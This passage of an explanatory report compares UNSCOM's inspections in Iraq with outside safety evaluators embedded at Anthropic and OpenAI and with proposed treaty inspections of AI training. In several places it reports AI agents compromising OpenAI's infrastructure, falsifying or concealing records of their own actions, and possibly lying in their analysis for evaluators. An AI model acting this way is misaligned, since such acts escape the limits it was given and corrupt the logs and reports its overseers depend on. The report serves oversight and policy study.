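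Anthropic's first named evaluator, the British AI firm Faculty, is in a more awkward position. Faculty is owned by the consulting company Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly for the work. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Yet Anthropic's post lists financial and operational independence as one of the four things a good evaluator needs, and the evaluators had objected to this kind of tie in their open letter.

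### OpenAI's agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes long passages of the announcement. OpenAI promised "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Each assessor got a defined subject:

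- Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for working against their developers, whether tests or internal use reveal such behaviour, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and set its own priorities within that run. The two also have a preliminary agreement on another test of the monitoring system.
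- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo published the most detail about its terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

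According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, and OpenAI may withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If the assessors are approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

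Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read Slack, where employees message each other. She said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

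Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought people should be glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily but should not accept it as fulfilling Altman's pledge. He noted that the company presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. He cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

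The seven arrangements compare as follows, as the companies and evaluators described them:

| Company and evaluator | Access | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Close to an employee's, except for listed categories | None | No veto; predefined cuts, which METR may dispute in public |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Not reported | Needs Anthropic's approval |
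| Anthropic and Faculty | Model tests and simulated attacks; details unsettled in September | Anthropic pays | Anthropic reserves approval for new firms |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four agreed claims, selected models and staff | Not reported | Two reports, after OpenAI's cuts |
| OpenAI and METR | One training run; a second project under discussion | None | After OpenAI's cuts |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals during training | Not reported | Mainly to OpenAI staff; some findings public |
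| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests | Not reported | After OpenAI's cuts |

### The same questions in Iraq

Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors, paid them and questioned them afterwards. METR employs its own staff. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR is funded by individuals, philanthropies and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. It can afford to turn down fees, with about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. But it depends on the companies for access to their models, and Faculty depends on Anthropic for its fee. Iraq suspected that inspectors were working for its enemies, whereas outsiders have more reason to suspect that evaluators inside AI companies will be too lenient with their hosts.

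In Iraq, the United States saw the U-2 film first, and from the spring of 1998 it saw the intercepts first too. An AI company already owns its records, so the main danger is that evaluators see only a selection of them without knowing it. METR's team at Anthropic can search many internal systems itself, while Apollo has to rely much more on what OpenAI provides.

Both UNSCOM and METR depended on an interested party to interpret their evidence. UNSCOM had to rely on foreign codebreakers. METR had a few days to read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but wrote that it could not rule them out.

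The 1991 letters had no rule on what inspectors could tell their own governments, and UNMOVIC's later one-way rule only stopped the commission from trading information. The AI companies can control what evaluators disclose, a protection Iraq lacked, and they can also edit the public report. The closest Iraq came to such control was the parking-lot bargain of 1991.

Editing the report makes the findings harder for others to check. On 5 November METR published a separate study of Anthropic, outside the embedded arrangement, which concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show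 others how to go faster, but admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

McCandlish had a reasonable argument, but outsiders would need to know the cause of the speed-up to judge the risk. A redaction, like a refusal at the bodyguards' office, is weak evidence, because a company with nothing alarming to hide would cut the same paragraphs.

Inspectors can discover things unrelated to their task. Ritter's teams read the logbooks of the president's guards, and three governments received his analysis. Anthropic's excluded categories work more like managed access, in which the host covers certain things in advance and opens the rest. Company hardware and the separation of METR's team limit what can leak afterwards, but evaluators may still remember what they saw.

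Evaluators may also find a danger outside their assignment that the public would want to know about. Agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, but this was outside the scope of the Hugging Face inquiry. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. METR has more freedom at Anthropic, where it can publish on incidents and company practices in general.

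When Iraq refused an inspection, UNSCOM had the Security Council behind it, sometimes Annan, and the threat of American and British bombing. An AI company has the last word when it refuses an evaluator, who can only complain publicly or leave. Anthropic compared its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but conceded that the parallel was imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can force the bank to comply.

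### Guests of the company

A company can end an outside evaluator's access by letting the agreement lapse. Iraq had no legal right to send UNSCOM away, though it did so in practice in 1998. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR said it had been "consciously aware" that its work might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this influenced its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its conclusions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access. UNSCOM's closest equivalent was its implicit deal with Aziz in June 1995 over a favourable report.

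A leak would also do a different kind of harm. The government that supplied much of UNSCOM's equipment and staff also bombed Iraq, so information about a barracks could get people killed. An AI company whose training method leaks loses money or its lead over a rival. That matters to OpenAI and Anthropic, which may soon sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, but it is a weaker reason to shut evaluators out. If McCandlish is right, though, leaked methods would also speed up the whole industry, and the harm would extend beyond the company.

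In Iraq, inspectors suspected their host of concealment, but at OpenAI the agents did some of the concealing, and they studied how to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Both the company and its evaluators wanted to know about this. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses in its production safeguards that the summer test revealed, although METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Iraq rarely had reason to welcome what inspectors found, but a company does, at least until a finding delays a product or alarms investors.

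Evaluators who sit in an office for months don't need surprise searches as UNSCOM did. With an employee's access, they can look at a system on any day without announcing it. If they have to request each document and conversation, the company learns what interests them, much as Iraq did when inspectors named a site in advance. The argument over whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise is therefore also about whether evaluators can investigate without revealing their interests to the company.

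AI company employees are also freer than the Iraqi scientists who refused UNMOVIC's private interviews. The three former OpenAI researchers lost their jobs and then criticised the company in public. But the risk of dismissal is enough to make many people cautious. METR's 14 October proposal that developers should allow private interviews with staff addresses this problem.

### Whether any evaluator has misused access

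By 28 November 2026 nobody had publicly shown that an evaluator inside an AI company had taken secrets to a rival or used its access for another purpose. The company worries that Reuters reported were about what might happen. In its report on the dismissals of OpenAI employees, The Wall Street Journal did not accuse the organisation that allegedly received the information of wrongdoing. If that organisation was METR, OpenAI trusted it enough to sign a new agreement about six weeks later.

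METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and in the other, they probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Neither incident was misuse by an evaluator, but an organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an obvious target, and outsiders could steal those secrets without an evaluator's help.

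The record is still short because the embedded teams started only weeks ago or have not started yet. In Iraq, if Gellman's sources were right, newspapers did not report the hidden antennas for about three years.

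## 2025 to 2026: proposals for treaty inspectors at AI facilities and the spying objection

OpenAI and Anthropic invited in their evaluators, who work for nonprofits and private firms. An American inspector at a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese inspector at one in Virginia, would represent a government that might go to war with the host. Researchers have drafted rules for such visits, but *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an August article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, still treated a US–China inspection agreement as hypothetical.

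### What the inspectors would do

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. They conceded that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign.

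Their draft limits the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some models near the state of the art needed in mid-2025. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need permission:

- The host state would report the run before it started and hand over all the training code and data for review.
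- Inspectors representing the United States and China would go to the site, check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and approve the run in writing. Either country could refuse.
- The treaty's technical body could monitor the run, ask for copies of the model and order a pause.

The draft also limits the inspectors, which the 1991 letters on Iraq hardly did. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building. The technical body's staff would view training data under supervision, with a log of what they opened. At facilities important to national security, foreign inspectors would get less physical access and the technical body would rely more on automated monitoring. This resembles Ekeus's rules for sensitive sites, except that the technical body, not the host, would coordinate which facilities got special treatment.

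The ban on removing data protects the host less than it appears to, because the technical body would pass information about declared runs to both governments anyway. The approved list of techniques probably protects the host more, since a run that uses only familiar methods reveals little worth stealing. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information, but think the danger from superintelligence is worse. They cite nuclear, naval and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for their training limits and chip controls. UNSCOM is not among them, perhaps because Iraq had no real choice about its terms.

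Other proposals concentrate on the methods of checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count chips and install cameras, so that no chips could leave a declared data centre unnoticed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes six layers of checks. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

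*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. Only countries whose regulatory systems the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. That would give states a reason to join. But it would also make a valuable trade depend on the inspectors' verdict, as the Security Council did with Iraqi oil, and whoever controlled the chips would have an interest in that verdict.

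| Proposal | Who or what does the checking | Limits on what outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors, plus a technical body that answers to both states | Supervised viewing; no removal of data; less access at sensitive sites |
| Scher and Thiergart | International inspectors, or chips that report their own location | A chip might reveal only its general location |
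| Baker and colleagues | Devices that both sides have vetted; interviewers; each state's intelligence services | Confidential analysis of the data; checks only on large-scale computing |
| Belfield | Auditors in each country, then an international agency | In one method, the auditor learns whether a chip is busy but not what it is computing |

### Why evidence of compliance is also intelligence

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a state has to reveal information to prove that it is keeping an agreement, and that this information can help an enemy attack it. Iraq is the paper's first case.

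Their model has two states. One of them, the host, might secretly arm, and the other offers it something in return for not doing so. The host will keep the agreement only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

In each period, τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to cheat, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is the agreement's total value to both sides, which is the most the other state could offer the host and then take away. G is how much better off the host would be if it succeeded than if the other side caught and punished it. The discount factor δ is below 1, so future gains are worth less than present ones. The left side is the host's expected loss from cheating and the right side is its expected gain.

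Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 3, G is 8, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. If an attempt has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, monitoring has to catch it 37 per cent of the time. If that chance rises to 30 per cent, monitoring has to catch the attempt 66 per cent of the time, so inspectors have to look more closely when a state can cheat faster.

Access also has an upper limit. The more the inspectors see, the better their government would do in a war, and past some point it would gain more by using the information than by keeping the agreement. The host can foresee this and will refuse that much access. An agreement is possible only if the least access that deters cheating is still safe for the host. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

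The conflict is much worse when the banned item shares a building with other secrets than when it is large and kept apart from them. Iraq was close to the worst case, since the same guards had hidden weapons and protected Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman cite captured recordings in which he and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. They go too far in concluding that, without this problem, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Iraq also obstructed inspectors to hide its past cheating, and the United States invaded even though Iraq had let UNMOVIC into every site, including palaces, in the winter of 2002–03.

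The Cold War evidence is more encouraging. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American plants. The final treaty, signed in 1987, had narrower inspections. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor distinguished banned missiles from permitted ones without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside, so the sensor measured the neutrons they gave off. They argue that nobody has a comparable measurement that would expose a dangerous AI system before it did harm. The amount of computation used to train a system is easier to measure, but it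 is only a rough guide to what the system can do.

### Looking for one undeclared training run

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and one suspects that a data centre in the other carried out such a run last month without declaring it. The site has 10,000 H100s, advanced AI chips made by the American company Nvidia.

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of these chips would need two years for a run of that size, or about 280,000 chip-hours. Ten thousand chips could finish it in 28 hours, using only about 4 per cent of the site's 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. To rule out the suspect run, the host would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the site's capacity that month, and nearly all of that work would be unrelated to the accusation.

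This is UNSCOM's material balance again, with the same weakness. The missing chip-hours might be a secret run, but they might also be broken machines or bad records. Daley lists much of what an inspector would ask for and could learn by accident:

| Check | What it shows about the suspect run | What else the inspector would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Count of chips | The largest run the site could have done | How much computing power the state could mobilise |
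| Records of use and power | When the chips were busy | How often the laboratory runs experiments, and how reliable its equipment is |
| Traffic between chips | Whether thousands of them were working on one job | Where the bottlenecks are and how the laboratory organises training |
| Rerunning some declared jobs | Whether the declared work is real | Code, data and possibly military or intelligence work |
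| Interviews with staff | Contradictions, or a confession | Who knows what, and whom a spy might approach |

An inspector could start with the least revealing check and stop once the answer was clear. But at this site, counting the chips would not answer the question, because there are 10,000, far more than the run requires. The inspector would soon need to see records of how the chips were used, and then the computing jobs themselves.

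Some technologies are easier to check than others. Daley takes an example from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a political science paper on technology with both civilian and military uses. A missile silo is a large, fixed object with one purpose, whereas a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germ weapons. AI data centres fall between the two. Their size and power use make them hard to hide, but the same chips may serve a chatbot one day and an intelligence agency the next.

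### Better analysis and the fear of it

Daley accepts that new technology can ease this problem by letting inspectors learn more from less intrusive checks, but argues that the analysis that finds a hidden run will also extract other secrets from the same data. Even a series of reports that only confirm a site's compliance could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite pictures, power use, job advertisements and published papers. The host also has to worry about what future AI systems will find in records the other side has kept.

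Daley thinks this could set off a vicious circle. A host that fears such analysis hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Politicians in the other country who dislike the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the host more afraid.

He points to the test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and opponents of a ban stressed that a state could muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the most alarming ones. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

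Daley has a good argument but no measurements, and some of the Cold War record is evidence against it. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of the missile-limitation talks that led to the 1972 agreement largely to better satellites. Satellites didn't need the host's permission, so improving them didn't cause a quarrel over access. Daley's circle applies mainly to data that the host must agree to hand over. If AI helped each side estimate the other's training runs from outside, the two sides might need fewer inspectors, though the host would lose some of its secrets either way.

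Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. The two sides would build the monitoring system to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the host could check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. In 1996 Iraq had only Ekeus's word that his inspectors had been ordered to attend only to banned weapons. Daley writes that "'trust the inspector' is not a security architecture", but he admits nobody has shown that filtering can work against a determined state.

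### Inspections between equals

The governments that wrote UNSCOM's rules never expected to host its inspectors. An agreement between the United States and China would be reciprocal, giving each country's inspectors the same rights in the other. Judging by the missile treaty, this would lead both sides to demand less. It would also give each a reason not to spy, because a government that planted an antenna would have to expect the other to do the same.

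But reciprocity would not remove the underlying problem. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend their model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold. The two countries would also have unequal amounts to lose. Daley notes that if a lead in AI could bring a lasting advantage, the country in front would have little reason to accept monitoring that warned its rival. Vaynman argues in a later book that political changes at home, such as a new leader, can make states that expect deception willing to risk an agreement with intensive verification. If so, the timing of an agreement might depend as much on domestic politics as on better sensors.

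Some of UNSCOM's problems would probably recur, including the question of who builds the monitoring equipment, which arose for UNSCOM when Gellman reported hidden antennas. One American company, Nvidia, designs most AI chips, and Scher and colleagues' draft allows for chips that report on their own use and that the treaty's council could switch off remotely. A Chinese official would have good reason to ask what else such a chip could do. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet any taps and sensors thoroughly, and they list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with checks built into chips.

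Another concern is how the information could be used in a war. Under the draft, every state would keep a register of its larger chip clusters, with their locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Scher and colleagues say openly that concentrating chips in known places makes them easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. The register could also help guide bombers, as Arkin says UNSCOM's site folders did, and this time the host state would know of that risk from the start.

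Governments would also be more open about spying. The draft leaves each state free to verify the agreement with its own satellites, intercepted signals and cyber operations, and Baker and colleagues treat intelligence as a regular layer of verification. American and Chinese inspectors would openly represent their governments, so there would be less deception than at UNSCOM, where inspectors signed contracts to report only to the chairman. But the line between permitted and forbidden collection would be hard to enforce, as it was with the American listening equipment in Baghdad.

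The biggest difference is what happens after a refusal. Iraq gave better access in March 1998 and in late 2002, when it faced a credible threat of attack. Under the draft, a council consisting at first of the United States and China would approve challenge inspections, and its proactive decisions would need both votes. Read literally, the draft lets either country block a search of its own territory. The other could then impose sanctions, leave the agreement or escalate, but no equivalent of the Security Council could rule that the refusal was a breach.

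### Checks without visitors

If the spying objection is mainly about human inspectors, the obvious response is to send fewer of them. Scher and Thiergart describe a chip that proves roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. They also suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips so that each group can answer users' questions but can't join a large training run. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends random chips a coded puzzle, and a late answer suggests that the chip is busy with undeclared work.

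These checks would keep foreigners out of the building and reveal little about the work inside, but most of them are not ready. Someone who extracted the secret key from a chip could make it report a false location, and Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they survey to need years of development. They describe finding a data centre that both sides trust to rerun declared jobs as "a tall order". They suggest using physical inspections where the technology falls short, so in the near term an agreement would probably need more inspectors on site. Baker and colleagues also think a determined state could get around the hardware checks until research advances, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation.

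Remote checks can also be used for spying, as UNSCOM's cameras were if Gellman's sources were right. Spies may find it harder to misuse a device through inspectors who never visit it, but the host still has to trust whoever made it.

Daley wants government agencies, laboratories and chip makers to start joint tests before any negotiation, unofficially if necessary, to learn what each method detects and what it leaks. Similar work by an international group of scientists for the nuclear test ban took two decades. AI negotiators would have much less time, because by Scher and colleagues' figures the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold every year. If the two sides spent three years testing how to enforce a limit on computation, the same limit would by then allow models that had needed 27 times as much when the tests began.
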